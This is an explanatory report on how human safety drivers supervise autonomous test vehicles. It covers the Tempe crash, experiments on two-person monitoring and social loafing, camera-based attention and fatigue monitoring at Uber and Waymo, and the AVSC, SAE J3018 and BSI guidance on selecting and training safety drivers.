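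A passenger who watches the road gives the crew another chance to notice a hazard, but usually cannot brake. The passenger must see the hazard, recognise that neither the car nor the driver is responding, and speak up. The driver must then understand the warning, look, and act. If the passenger took a second and a half to notice and call out, and the driver took another second and a half to brake, the delay would have been slightly too long for the car in Tempe to stop before reaching Herzberg. With full braking, it would have reached the point of impact at about 24 mph, instead of the actual 39. At Uber's new limit of 25 mph, the crew would have had three seconds to spare. A second observer therefore helps much more at low speed, when there is time to pass on a warning.

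A passenger who watches the driver can act before any hazard appears, instead of having to react to one in time. In Tempe, a colleague could have told the driver to put her phone away at any point in the trip, without needing a brake pedal.

A passenger can see a driver using a phone or closing their eyes, but not a lapse of concentration. The passenger must also be willing to repeatedly correct a colleague who may have more experience.

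The second crew member can independently catch the car's mistakes only by watching the road. Watching the driver keeps the driver attentive, which may be more useful when the main danger is sleep or a phone. Taking notes interferes with both jobs, since a passenger who is typing isn't looking at the road or the driver. Uber had its passenger-seat specialist take notes and watch the road, and used a camera to check the driver's attention, whereas Waymo's night-time co-drivers were there to watch the driver.

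### How much two people can miss together

Guidance for French inspectors gives more credit to an operator when another person checks their work. A developer might claim similar credit for a second safety driver, but how much is justified depends on whether the two people miss the same things.

Suppose that each person misses one failure in ten. If their misses are independent, both miss the same failure only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time, or once in 100. Now suppose that half of each person's misses come from a condition that affects both of them, such as glare or boredom. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The shared condition makes both people miss 5% of failures. Each also misses about 5% for reasons of his or her own, and these coincide only occasionally:

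both miss = 0.05 + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.0525, or about 1 in 19

The second person has therefore cut the number of missed failures by a factor of about 1.9, not 10. Even a small shared portion uses up much of the expected benefit:

| Share of each person's misses with a common cause | Failures that both miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 |
| 10% | 1 in 55 |
| 25% | 1 in 33 |
| 50% | 1 in 19 |
| All | 1 in 10 |

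These figures are invented, but two people in a test car do work under shared conditions. They look through the same windscreen into the same darkness, work the same shift and sit through the same uneventful loops. At Uber, operators also attended a daily briefing on the latest tests and software upgrades, so a crew could start its shift with the same mistaken confidence in a new version. A passenger is likely to overlook the same hard-to-notice failures that make up most of a single driver's misses.

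The calculation assumes that each person works as hard in a pair as alone. Psychologists have tested that assumption, and it often fails.

### Experiments with two monitors

People tend to put less effort into a task when they share responsibility for it, which psychologists call social loafing. The best-known test of whether this cancels the benefit of a second monitor is *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), which compared people working alone with two-person crews. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that an automated aid had failed to announce, and as likely to follow the aid when it was wrong.

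*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. The participants in the simulated flights were 144 students, not pilots, who formed 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews. An automated aid prompted them to press buttons in response to events on the screen, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The gauges and the map were always right, so a participant who checked them could have avoided every error. In the two-person crews, only the pilot pressed the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

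Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crew size had no significant effect on either number, but the second person may still have helped. Judging by the spread of the scores, the experiment was large enough to detect the large improvement expected from two independent monitors, but it could easily have missed one of a quarter or a third.

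Skitka also found that participants who were taught about these two types of error followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 on average compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events. Safety drivers mostly face unannounced events, which is a reason not to expect too much from classroom training on complacency.

Skitka's experiment counted errors but did not measure how hard each person was checking. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of their tasks was to check 144 decisions by an automatic controller against the raw data. Half believed they alone were responsible for this. The others knew that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same decisions and that the experimenters would evaluate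 only the team's result. Dividers separated the partners, who were not allowed to talk.

| | Decisions fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112.28 |
| Person working with a partner | 84.56 |
| Two partners combined | 125.00 |

People with a partner each made about a quarter fewer checks than people working alone, and the gap grew over the session. Together, the two partners checked more decisions than one person alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. There were too few participants to rule out a modest benefit from working in pairs.

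The teams lost most of the expected benefit of a second person to loafing rather than to common causes. Each partner checked 59% of the decisions, compared with 78% for people working alone. Two people working independently at 59% would together cover about 83%. The real teams covered 87%, so the partners were not skipping the same decisions. If each had kept up the 78% rate, they would have covered about 95%.

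That experiment measured checking but not failure detection, because the controller never failed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reported two further experiments that measured both. People who shared the task and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined teams did no better than one person. When people expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and teams of two did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had similarly reported that people who shared the task checked less than those working alone, unless they knew that someone would track their individual results.

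In the earlier example, a 25% loss in each person's detection rate is enough to cancel the second person's contribution. Someone who catches 90% of failures alone would catch 67.5% with a partner and miss 32.5%. Even if their misses were independent, two such people would both miss about 10.6% of failures (0.325 × 0.325), slightly more than the 10% that one attentive person would miss alone. If half of their misses had a common cause, they would both miss about 19%.

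A second person still improves reliability if the loss of effort is smaller. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a 2004 calculation by Sagan in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. In that calculation, crews of two or three are more reliable than one person, and only larger crews are less reliable.

People also relax when their partner is a machine. The Psychologist describes a later experiment by Cymek and colleagues in which 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Those working with a robot found an average of 3.3 defects in the five cases compared, while those working alone found 4.2, according to Talking Logistics' *"Social Loafing" in Human-Robot Teams* (2023). A passenger who knows that a camera is also watching the driver might relax in the same way, although the experiment did not test this.

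### From the laboratory to the passenger seat

Skitka's co-pilots are the closest match to the person in the passenger seat of a test car. They had other work to do and could not press the buttons, so they had to tell the pilot about anything they noticed in time for the pilot to act. Her result suggests that telling a busy second person to help with monitoring achieves little. A developer could remove the passenger's other work, or fit a second brake pedal, as driving schools do, so that the passenger could stop the car without first persuading the driver. With a pedal, the passenger would find it hard, as the driver does, to decide when to intervene, and might brake when the driver was about to steer. A passenger needs controls even more when nobody sits behind the wheel, as in the Tesla robotaxis that later carried a monitor in the passenger seat.

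Conditions in the Berlin experiments were less like those in a test car. Participants could not see or speak to each other, so they could not wake a partner, point out a hazard or tell someone to put down a phone. The experiments are therefore not evidence against Waymo's use of a second person to watch the first. Conversation may also help keep a bored driver awake, though it can take attention from the road. People in a test car could also be hurt in a crash, which ought to motivate them more than the 15 euros or course credit that the students received, although that risk did not keep Waymo's driver awake.

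The finding about individual feedback is the most useful to a developer, because a test car already records so much. Uber's new camera system checked the attention of the specialist in the driver's seat and sent reports to a supervisor. It did not check the specialist in the passenger seat, whose notes recorded only what he or she had noticed. In the laboratory, this kind of shared responsibility without individual feedback made people check less.

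A developer could close this gap by recording when the passenger calls out a hazard and comparing those calls with the driver's takeovers and the car's logs. Staging failures on a closed course would be a stricter test, especially if the driver deliberately did nothing and the passenger had to respond. The results would show how often each person misses a failure and how often both miss the same one. Both rates are needed to measure what the second person adds.

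## Attention monitoring, fatigue rules and shift limits, from 2018

Uber had filmed its safety drivers before the Tempe crash, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When the company resumed automated driving in December 2018, it added software that analysed the video during the drive and sounded an alert if the driver looked away. Waymo later described a system that combines similar software with people watching live video. Both companies also took measures against fatigue, since alerts do little for a driver who is falling asleep.

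### How a camera estimates attention

A driver monitoring system consists of a camera pointed at the driver's face and software that estimates whether the driver is attentive. The camera often uses infrared light, which works in the dark and can show the eyes behind sunglasses. The software finds the head in each image, locates points such as the corners of the eyes, and uses their positions to calculate which way the head is facing. Systems that also track the eyes can detect when a driver looks down without moving their head.

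The software then assigns each look to a gaze zone, such as the windscreen, a mirror or the centre console. The simplest attention score is the share of the last few seconds that the driver spent looking at the road. Eyelids need a separate measure because a driver can face the road while falling asleep. Slow blinks, long closures and a rising share of time with the eyes shut are signs of drowsiness.

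Gaze zones count every look through the windscreen equally. In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023), Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues tried to identify which vehicles and pedestrians a driver had looked at. Their software used four points on the face (the outer corners of the eyes and the angles of the jaw) to calculate how far the head had turned left or right. The car's cameras and lidar located vehicles and pedestrians up to 15 metres ahead and 10 metres to either side.

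The software counted an object as observed if it lay within a 10-degree region in the direction the head was facing. An object in the next 5 degrees counted as half observed, because people notice some things at the edge of their vision. The system did not track the eyes, so these regions also had to allow for eye movements.

Seven people took turns as safety driver over 25 laps of a route in Sydney. The researchers focused on a T-junction where the car turned into a busier street with many pedestrians. For each lap, they calculated what share of the detected vehicles and pedestrians the driver had observed. They then used a clustering algorithm, which groups similar measurements without being given correct answers, to sort the laps into "regular" and "low" attention.

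| Lap | Regular attention | Low attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (seven drivers) | 7 | 0 |
| 2 (seven drivers) | 3 | 4 |
| 3 (seven drivers) | 4 | 3 |
| 4 to 7 (one driver) | 1 | 3 |

Gerling Konrad and colleagues attribute the drop after the first lap to automation complacency. They may be right, but one driver accounts for five of the ten low-attention laps, and a clustering algorithm set to form two groups will always produce a lower one. The researchers did not check the labels against how quickly the drivers responded to a hazard. The count also included parked cars, which a driver has less reason to look at on a second lap.

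A more serious problem for safety drivers is that this approach counts only the pedestrians the car detects. If the car misses a pedestrian, the driver's score is the same whether or not the driver saw that person, even though safety drivers are there to catch the hazards the car misses. False detections can also distort the score. One driver scored 100% for observing pedestrians on a lap where the car had made only one detection, which was probably false.

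### When to sound the alarm

A monitoring system also needs a rule for when to alert the driver. Many rules limit how long a single glance away from the road can last. A short limit produces alerts when the driver checks a mirror or enters a note on a tablet, while a long one lets the car travel far unsupervised.

The Tempe recordings show how much the limit matters. At 44 mph, the car needed about 70 feet to stop under hard braking, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at full speed. The driver's last look down began about 6 seconds before impact:

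time left to start braking ≈ 6 − 1.1 − alert limit = 4.9 seconds − alert limit

An alert after two seconds would have left the safety driver 2.9 seconds to start braking. An alert after three seconds would have left 1.9, and one after four seconds 0.9. After five seconds, it would have been too late. Earlier in the trip, she had taken three seconds to respond to the system's disengagement alert, although nothing was in the car's way then. With the same response time, even a two-second limit would have been slightly too long.

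An alert would probably have helped more earlier in the trip. In the three minutes before the crash, seven of the driver's 23 downward glances lasted at least three seconds. A three-second limit would have triggered repeated alerts, any of which might have led her to put the phone away, but it would have missed the other 16 glances. To catch a driver who looks down briefly but often, the software must also add up the time spent looking away over a longer period.

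Gaps in the eye-tracking data complicate the choice of limit. *Adaptive automation* describes an experiment with automation that switched on and off according to where the driver was looking. The eye tracker sometimes lost the driver's eyes and had more trouble with some people than with others, so a system that is accurate on average can still protect some drivers poorly. The experimenters used filters of 1.5 and 4.5 seconds to keep the system from reacting to blinks and other short gaps. Such filters prevent false alarms but also delay genuine ones.

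Even an accurate drowsiness detector can produce mostly false alarms, because drivers are alert most of the time. Suppose that drivers are drowsy for one minute in every 100, which is 60 minutes in 100 hours of testing. These invented figures compare two settings of the same detector:

| Setting | Drowsy minutes caught | Drowsy minutes missed | Alert minutes wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
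|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 54 | 6 | 119 | About 30% |
| Strict: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 42 | 18 | 30 | Nearly 60% |

The strict setting produces three times as many missed minutes as the sensitive one. With the sensitive setting, about seven in ten flags are wrong, and drivers and supervisors may learn to ignore them. A developer can partly avoid this trade-off by using the sensitive setting and having a person check each flag, but that takes staff and time.

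### Uber's chime and its limits on driving time

Uber fitted its test cars with a commercial fleet-management system made by Nauto, with one camera facing the road and another facing the specialist in the driver's seat. According to the NTSB, the system sounded a chime when it detected that the specialist had looked away from the road for several seconds. It also sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video and decided whether to act. Uber said it used the system as a coaching tool.

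The system selected footage for review, so supervisors no longer had to wait for a complaint before checking the video, and the chime could alert the driver while the car was still moving. However, the NTSB does not give the exact time limit or the number of alerts, and it reports no evidence that drivers looked away less often. A glance of "several seconds" is long even at Uber's reduced speed. A car travelling at 25 mph covers 110 feet in three seconds, nearly five times the distance it needs to stop.

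Uber also limited each specialist to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a mandatory break after two. It based its fatigue policy on the North American Fatigue Management Program, which provides training and guidance for commercial drivers and their employers. It aligned its drug-testing policy with federal rules for commercial drivers and gave the NTSB records of pre-employment and random tests. Any employee could now report a safety concern and request that testing stop.

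The two-hour limit is easy to audit and probably helps with tiredness, but complacency develops much sooner. In the 1993 flight-simulator experiment, people missed more failures after about 20 minutes, and Google's employees behaved incautiously in most sessions longer than half an hour. A break can restore alertness but is less likely to undo the trust a driver has built up over weeks of watching the car perform well.

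### Waymo's fatigue framework

Waymo has published a much more detailed approach, which draws on standards issued as late as 2021. In it, Favaro and colleagues distinguish sleep-related fatigue from task-related fatigue, which comes from the work itself. The two can occur separately or add together, so a well-rested driver can still become drowsy on a monotonous drive. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) reports a test-track experiment that recorded brain activity and also linked automated driving to both fatigue and too little mental work.

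The framework contains 20 practices, which apply before, during and after a drive and fall into three layers: prevention, monitoring and mitigation.

Prevention starts with training on the causes and signs of fatigue. New specialists first work with a second specialist and must pass an assessment before they drive alone. When shift times change, employers should move them later rather than earlier, because people sleep better that way. In one example, the start of the shift moves by two hours a day for two days.

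When specialists begin or resume supervising the car, they also rate their sleepiness over the previous five minutes on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which has nine points from extremely alert to extremely sleepy. If the rating is 6, "some signs of sleepiness", or higher, the specialist and the supervisor should consider an extra break, after which the specialist completes the survey again. Favaro and colleagues advise employers not to use these ratings to judge performance, because that would give specialists a reason to overstate their alertness.

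**Monitoring** combines an automated camera system with trained people who watch video of the drivers remotely. They use a five-level scale adapted from a method developed at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute:

| Level | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| Not drowsy | Fast blinks, short glances at the surroundings |
| Slightly drowsy | Slower blinks, longer and less alert glances |
| Moderately drowsy | Rubbing the face or eyes, restlessness, staring at fixed points |
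| Very drowsy | Eyelids closed for two seconds or longer, eyes rolling |
| Extremely drowsy | Eyelids closed for more than four seconds, periods of inactivity |

When the camera system detects fatigue, it can alert the driver with a tone, a vibrating seat and a flashing light. It also sends the video to several raters, who assess it independently. If a rater making a routine check notices severe fatigue first, a supervisor acts immediately while other raters review the video. The raters do not know whether a video comes from a routine check or an alert, so the alert cannot influence their judgement.

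At 45 mph, a car travels about 130 feet in the two seconds of eye closure that mark a driver as very drowsy. Detecting lower levels of drowsiness is therefore more useful for preventing a crash, but their signs, such as face-rubbing and staring, are subtler. Favaro and colleagues recommend several raters and several kinds of measurement, partly because earlier research found problems with observers' ratings of sleepiness.

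Fatigue mitigation includes short tasks that keep the driver engaged. If the driver has had little recent interaction with the car, the system may play a spoken question about the driving conditions, which the driver answers by pressing a button on the steering wheel. If the driver misses it, the system may play another, and after a second miss support staff may contact the driver or start watching the video. If the results suggest severe fatigue, the vehicle may be pulled over. Drivers are allowed to ignore any question when the road needs their attention.

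These tasks partly solve the problem of testing a safety driver without creating danger. A driver who repeatedly fails to answer is probably not fit to supervise the car. A correct answer is weaker evidence, because it shows that the driver is awake and listening but not that they would notice the car failing to yield. Favaro and colleagues also say that the gain in alertness is short-lived, so the system has to repeat the tasks.

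Supervisors may suggest a break, some exercise or a conversation. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) tested conversation by having some participants talk with an AI agent during monotonous laps in a Level 3 car. The participants had an easier job than safety drivers, since they could take their hands off the wheel and only had to take over when prompted.

Another measure guards against a driver switching off the automated system without noticing. The car signals the change to manual control and sounds a second alert if the driver does not seem to have taken over. If the driver still does not respond, the system may notify support staff. This might not have prevented Waymo's 2018 freeway crash, which began with the same kind of mistake. The driver had apparently slept through two sounds, and the car would probably have crashed before support staff could reach him. In such cases, it matters more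 to keep drivers from falling asleep and to detect sooner when they do.

Waymo has found limits to how well the co-drivers it added earlier can guard against fatigue, so it treats them as one layer of protection among several. The person in the passenger seat cannot see the driver's face clearly, may be busy with other tasks, and can also become drowsy. Specialists told Waymo that they were reluctant to report a colleague they felt close to and took pride in not appearing tired themselves. They tended to time their extra breaks around their partner's needs. Some assumed that all was well until their partner said otherwise, much like the participants in laboratory studies who checked less when they shared responsibility.

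The framework provides thresholds and procedures, but few results. Favaro and colleagues do not report how many fatigue events Waymo's system detects or misses, or whether such events have become less common. They say that several methods need more research into their accuracy and effectiveness, especially for people who supervise advanced automation. Waymo says its experience supports the framework, but outsiders cannot check this without the figures. Much of the document describes what employers should or may do. The specialists work for Waymo's transportation partners, so those companies decide many of the breaks and changes of duty.

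### Eyes on the road and readiness to act

A camera can show that a driver is looking at a phone, but it reveals less about one who is looking at the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments on such drivers at Volvo Cars, in which 106 people supervised highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

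Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limitations and the driver's responsibilities did not prevent this. The researchers stress the role of mistaken expectations about what the car will do. Victor later co-wrote Waymo's framework, which cites this result to support its view that gaze alone does not show engagement.

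With only 76 participants, the estimate is rough, and the standard confidence interval runs from about 19% to 39%. The rate also shouldn't be used to estimate how often professional safety drivers fail, because they see more of the system's mistakes and know that finding them is their job. Some participants may have felt safer on a test track than on a public road, or thought that a garbage bag was harmless. However, the experiment lasted only half an hour, and a safety driver who sees the same car handle the same situation correctly for weeks could develop stronger expectations.

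The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* supports this. Drivers using automation made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than those driving manually, and came closer in time to a collision. Automation had no consistent effect on how soon they first looked at a hazard, and the paper reports the one significant difference as a possible false positive. The delay therefore seems to have arisen mainly between seeing the hazard and acting, when a supervising driver has to decide whether the car will respond.

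Automation can also change how people watch the road. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* found that when the car was steering, drivers looked further ahead and followed each point on the road for less time. The study suggests that they were compensating for being less certain of the car's path. A monitoring system that treats the windscreen as a single zone would record full attention whether the driver or the car was steering.

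Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, compared where 34 people looked in a driving simulator. The simulated Level 3 car asked them to take over at various points. Unlike drivers in most earlier studies, they had no other task, which makes them more like safety drivers.

In a study by Cai and colleagues, safety drivers spent about the same share of their time looking through the windscreen whether they or the car was driving. The estimated share was 12% lower during manual driving, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the car was driving, they looked at its tablet about 1.6 times as much and at the speedometer about a third as much. Cai and colleagues describe manual driving as more focused on the road, but their estimates do not show a clear difference.

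The absence of other tasks may explain this. Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers directed 41.2% of their gaze at the road during automated driving, compared with 75.4% during manual driving. Banning phones and other distractions may therefore keep a safety driver's eyes on the road, but the Volvo experiment shows that this is not enough. Together, these studies suggest that a gaze camera can detect that a driver is not ready more reliably than it can confirm that a driver is ready.

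*Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used data from 54 participants in the test-track experiments to develop an algorithm for predicting who would crash. It identified three patterns in their behaviour before the obstacle appeared. The algorithm is more relevant to a safety driver than a glance limit because it aims to predict a failed takeover directly. But patterns found in so few people may not hold for others, so a developer would need to test the algorithm on new drivers and on its own vehicles before relying on it.

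### Pay, pressure and being watched

A driver's willingness to take over, or to admit being tired, also depends on the employer. For *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 current and former safety drivers from eight companies in China between March and July 2022. The drivers tested Level 3 and Level 4 prototypes, and most did so on city streets. They had driven professionally for almost seven years on average, many of them in taxis or for ride-hailing platforms.

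Most of the drivers had low incomes and few other ways to make a living. One said the pay was not very good but covered his needs, and that the insurance and housing contributions made the job better than driving for a ride-hailing company. Employers commonly judged drivers on mileage, hours and, most importantly, accident rates. Eight drivers said their companies would punish or even dismiss them for an accident.

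The companies gave conflicting instructions about when to take over. One driver said his employer wanted him to wait longer before intervening, because an early takeover prevented the company from seeing what the car would have done. Another said his manager told drivers to take over as soon as anything felt wrong. A third occasionally let the car behave strangely on an empty road out of curiosity, although he knew that he should not and that the system might record it. A camera that measures gaze would not detect these differences.

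Most of the drivers (21) said they preferred to take control in a risky situation, even if the car's decision might be correct. This should make them less likely to repeat the mistake of the drivers on Volvo's test track. But this is only what they said they would do, and the Volvo participants had also received instructions about their responsibilities.

When the software changed, engineers usually gave the drivers only a rough description of the new version. Drivers then had to find its weaknesses on the road. Some complained that their companies ignored the faults they reported. One repeatedly reported a problem at the same intersection, but the car kept making the same mistake.

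Of the 26 safety drivers interviewed, 24 said that supervising the car required much more attention than driving it. Few said that their attention declined, even over long periods, and some felt that it increased. These accounts offer little support for the common picture of a bored safety driver. The drivers did describe the work as exhausting, and one said he was very tired at the end of the day.

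Chu and colleagues suggest several explanations. City traffic is varied and unpredictable, the drivers were trained professionals whose own safety was at stake, and they usually drove for no more than an hour at a time, half as long as Uber allowed before a mandatory break. The researchers also caution that drivers may not have wanted to admit neglecting their duties. Drivers may also be unaware of their own lapses, since vigilance can decline before a person feels sleepy, according to Favaro and colleagues. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of how well drivers do the work, though they are good evidence of how demanding it feels.

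A driver whose pay or job depends on completing miles without trouble has a reason to hide sleepiness, and one who expects punishment for every camera alert may learn to face the camera without concentrating on the road. Waymo sensibly advises employers to keep self-reported sleepiness out of performance assessments and suggests giving tired drivers useful work away from the road. But under the same framework, a driver who keeps showing signs of fatigue can lose permission to operate the cars. Employers need that power, but it gives tired drivers a reason to rate their sleepiness 5 instead of 6.

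## Industry guidance on selecting, training and supervising safety drivers, 2019 to 2021

For about a year after the Tempe crash, developers worked out their own rules for safety drivers. In April 2019 SAE International, Ford, General Motors and Toyota founded the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) to agree on common practices for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles. Uber's self-driving unit, Daimler, Lyft and Honda had joined by early November. That month the consortium published its first guideline, *Best Practice for in-vehicle fallback test driver (safety operator) selection* (2019). Five companies contributed to it, including Uber's unit.

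AVSC announced that all its members would support the guideline in their safety operations, although its use is voluntary. The guideline calls the safety driver an in-vehicle fallback test driver (IFTD), a term from SAE. The IFTD's two functions are to anticipate a failure and to control the vehicle if one occurs.

### From applicant to safety driver

AVSC sets its firmest numbers for the selection of safety drivers. A candidate needs a valid licence for the class of vehicle, at least three years of driving experience, and no serious moving violations, such as drink-driving or street racing, in the previous three years. The company also checks at least three years of criminal records, and any felony in that period disqualifies the candidate. A third party tests for five types of drug, and the candidate must pass a basic driving assessment.

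The company must also judge the candidate's mindset through interviews and questionnaires. AVSC wants people who are interested in new technology but not "naively confident" in it, and who expect the system to fail. The experiment at Volvo Cars, in which people watched the road and still hit the obstacle, supports looking for this mindset. However, AVSC does not recommend a particular questionnaire or passing score, and a candidate who is sceptical at the interview may become less sceptical after months of watching the car drive well.

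Trainees complete basic training without automation. They start in a classroom and move to a closed course, where they learn about stopping distances, evasive manoeuvres, defensive driving and how to notice when their attention is slipping. They then drive manually in and around the area where the company will test the ADS. To continue, they must pass a written exam and show their driving skills to an experienced instructor.

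In the next stage, trainees learn what each sensor does well and badly, so that they know how far to trust the system in changing conditions. They also learn to tell whether the system is on. On a closed course, they first watch the car handle scripted scenarios with a known outcome. Instructors then use fault injection, in which they deliberately cause a failure or create a situation the system cannot handle, and the trainee has to take over. Trainees also practise with a degraded system to learn how its behaviour changes. Companies can use simulators for scenarios that might injure someone.

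Fault injection is the most useful part of training for judging whether someone can do the job, because the instructor knows when the failure will occur and can time the response. AVSC requires a written test and a closed-course assessment at the end of this stage, but it does not set the number of faults, the time allowed for a takeover or the pass mark. A company could follow the guideline by injecting three faults on the last afternoon of the course, or by injecting 200 over several weeks and timing every response.

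Trainees then supervise the ADS on public roads while experienced staff check their skills in increasingly complex traffic. Some begin by riding along or working as the co-driver. AVSC sets no minimum hours or miles for this stage. It forbids fault injection on public roads. This is sensible, but it means a company can measure a driver's response to a sudden failure in real traffic only when one happens on its own.

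Qualified drivers take further written tests on the current hardware and software and have their driving skills re-evaluated. Refresher training includes fault injection and evasive manoeuvres, because drivers rarely use these skills on the road. Companies also monitor driving records and test for drugs, either at random or on reasonable suspicion. They choose how often to re-evaluate each driver, but should review the training curriculum at least once a year. AVSC suggests looking at trainees' reactions, learning, behaviour and outcomes. A serious review of behaviour and outcomes would have to cover how drivers perform on the road after the course.

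### The rules for a working day

Before a trip, the crew checks the vehicle and its sensors, and a manager briefs them on the route, the weather, software updates and the system's known limitations. The support team also checks that the crew is rested and unaffected by medication or other substances. If the crew, the vehicle or the trip changes, these steps start again. The safety drivers interviewed in China rarely got such a full briefing on new software.

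AVSC bars the driver from using a personal electronic device during the trip, and the co-driver from using one while the ADS is driving. It also bans eating, smoking and headphones, and says people in the car should talk only about safe operation. The limit on conversation removes a distraction, but it also rules out the ordinary talk that might keep a bored driver awake.

After the trip, the crew reports problems to engineers and documents every unplanned intervention and its outcome. These records could show how well drivers respond, but they include only failures that someone noticed.

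| Subject | What AVSC specifies | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The order of the stages and the tests between them | Hours, number of injected faults, pass marks |
| Crew size | At least two people in early-stage testing | When one person is enough |
| Breaks | 15 minutes for every two hours of ADS operation, as a baseline | Adjustments for the route, the system and the driver's rest |
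| Shift length | A written limit on hours worked in any 24 | The limit |
| Attention monitoring | "Some type" of monitoring and recording | The technology, the alert limit, how often to review recordings |
| Re-evaluation | Knowledge and driving skills | How often |

AVSC acknowledges that there is no definitive research on shift limits for safety drivers, so it refers companies to federal rules for other jobs and lets them choose the most relevant. These rules allow pilots eight or nine hours of flight time, truck drivers 11 hours of driving and certain railway employees 12 hours of work. A company that chose the trucking rule could have someone supervise an ADS for 11 hours in a day, with five 15-minute breaks. That is nearly three times Uber's limit at the time, and the trucking rule applies to people who are actively steering. AVSC does tell companies to consider the complexity of the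 route and the maturity of the system.

The recommendation on crew size is harder to defend. AVSC recommends a second person in early-stage testing to monitor everything else while the driver concentrates on safety. This is a sensible way to share the workload, since an immature system gives the crew more to do. But AVSC also warns that drivers must stay vigilant for longer periods as the technology improves and failures become rarer. A company that removes the second person once the system has matured loses someone who could notice a drowsy or distracted driver, just as those problems become more likely. Uber switched to one-person crews when testing seemed to be going well. AVSC defines "early-stage" broadly, as demonstrating a prototype in its operational environment, which could describe most road testing, but it gives no criteria for deciding when that stage is over.

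The guideline is also loose on monitoring. AVSC recommends real-time warnings, depending on the system under test, but lets companies review trip data "periodically" if their equipment does not provide warnings. These reviews would be useful only if companies did them far more often than Uber reviewed recordings before the crash, and the guideline does not set a minimum frequency.

### How SAE adopted the guidance

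SAE International published a new edition of its guideline J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of SAE Level 3, 4, and 5* (2019), in September 2019, and AVSC used the edition's definition of an IFTD two months later. According to Gardner Business Media's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*, the new edition recommended two people in a test vehicle, partly so that they could keep each other attentive. It also distinguished the skills needed for early prototypes, whose drivers should train in emergency handling, from those needed for more advanced vehicles.

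The next edition of J3018, SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*, is dated 4 December 2020. SAE International says it revised the document to incorporate AVSC's guideline and to reclassify J3018 from an information report, which mainly collects reference material, to a recommended practice, which advises engineers on how to do something. The new status made J3018 a more natural benchmark for an audit, but did not make it compulsory.

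SAE's 2020 edition applies to prototypes at Levels 3 to 5, whereas AVSC had left out Level 3. It covers training, workload, the choice of test routes, pre-trip checks, driver monitoring, debriefing and incident response. SAE also expects novice testers to work with experienced ones, and managers to explain updates that affect how the vehicle performs.

SAE says that a developer who adds hardware or software to a production car without following the manufacturer's specifications should check that the additions do not interfere with the car's own systems. Uber's radar, for example, could interfere with Volvo's. SAE also says that a qualified person should assess the risk before anyone adjusts the ADS software during a road test.

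J3018 is about people who sit in prototypes on public roads. It does not cover tests on closed courses, tests of individual components, simulation except for training, or driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2. It also excludes remote test drivers, because SAE judged too little was known about them to give even preliminary guidance.

The 2020 edition also excludes the collection and retention of performance data on prototypes and their safety drivers, an exclusion that does not appear in the 2019 statement of scope. SAE International says that such data raises legal and risk-management issues, and reminds companies to consider privacy, auditable procedures and the needs of crash investigators. Its caution is understandable because a record of drivers' mistakes could be used against a company in court. But without this data, a company cannot tell what share of failures its drivers miss. The 2020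 edition is still the current revision of J3018.

BSI, Britain's national standards body, published its own guide, PAS 1884, *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling. Guide* (2021), on 30 November 2021. Like J3018, it covers selection, fitness to drive, training in expected and unexpected vehicle behaviour, skills tests and refresher courses. It also covers trials on private land and operators who stand outside the vehicle but keep it in sight, which J3018 does not. It includes training and performance records, while J3018 leaves out at least the performance records. BSI does not intend the guide as an accreditation or certification system. The guide is free to download, whereas the 13-page J3018 cost $112.

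### Matching the driver to the system's failures

AVSC leaves the behaviour and reliability of the ADS out of its guideline and says that companies should evaluate them through simulation, subsystem tests and closed-course tests before road testing. Koopman and Osyk had argued in April 2019, seven months before the guideline appeared, that a safety case has to cover the system and the driver together.

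Koopman (2019) describes how a driver's attention declines in stages as the software improves. A car that tries to leave the road every few seconds should not be tested on public roads. While failures are still fairly frequent, the main risks are that the driver responds poorly or eventually tires. Koopman calls the next stage, when failures are infrequent but still common enough to be dangerous, the "valley of degraded supervision". After that stage, a system that detects its own problems and gives enough warning can help even a fairly disengaged driver take over in time.

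Koopman and Osyk illustrate this with hypothetical curves, so developers cannot use them to determine where the valley begins or how deep it is. They advise developers to revisit the safety case periodically as the failure rate falls.

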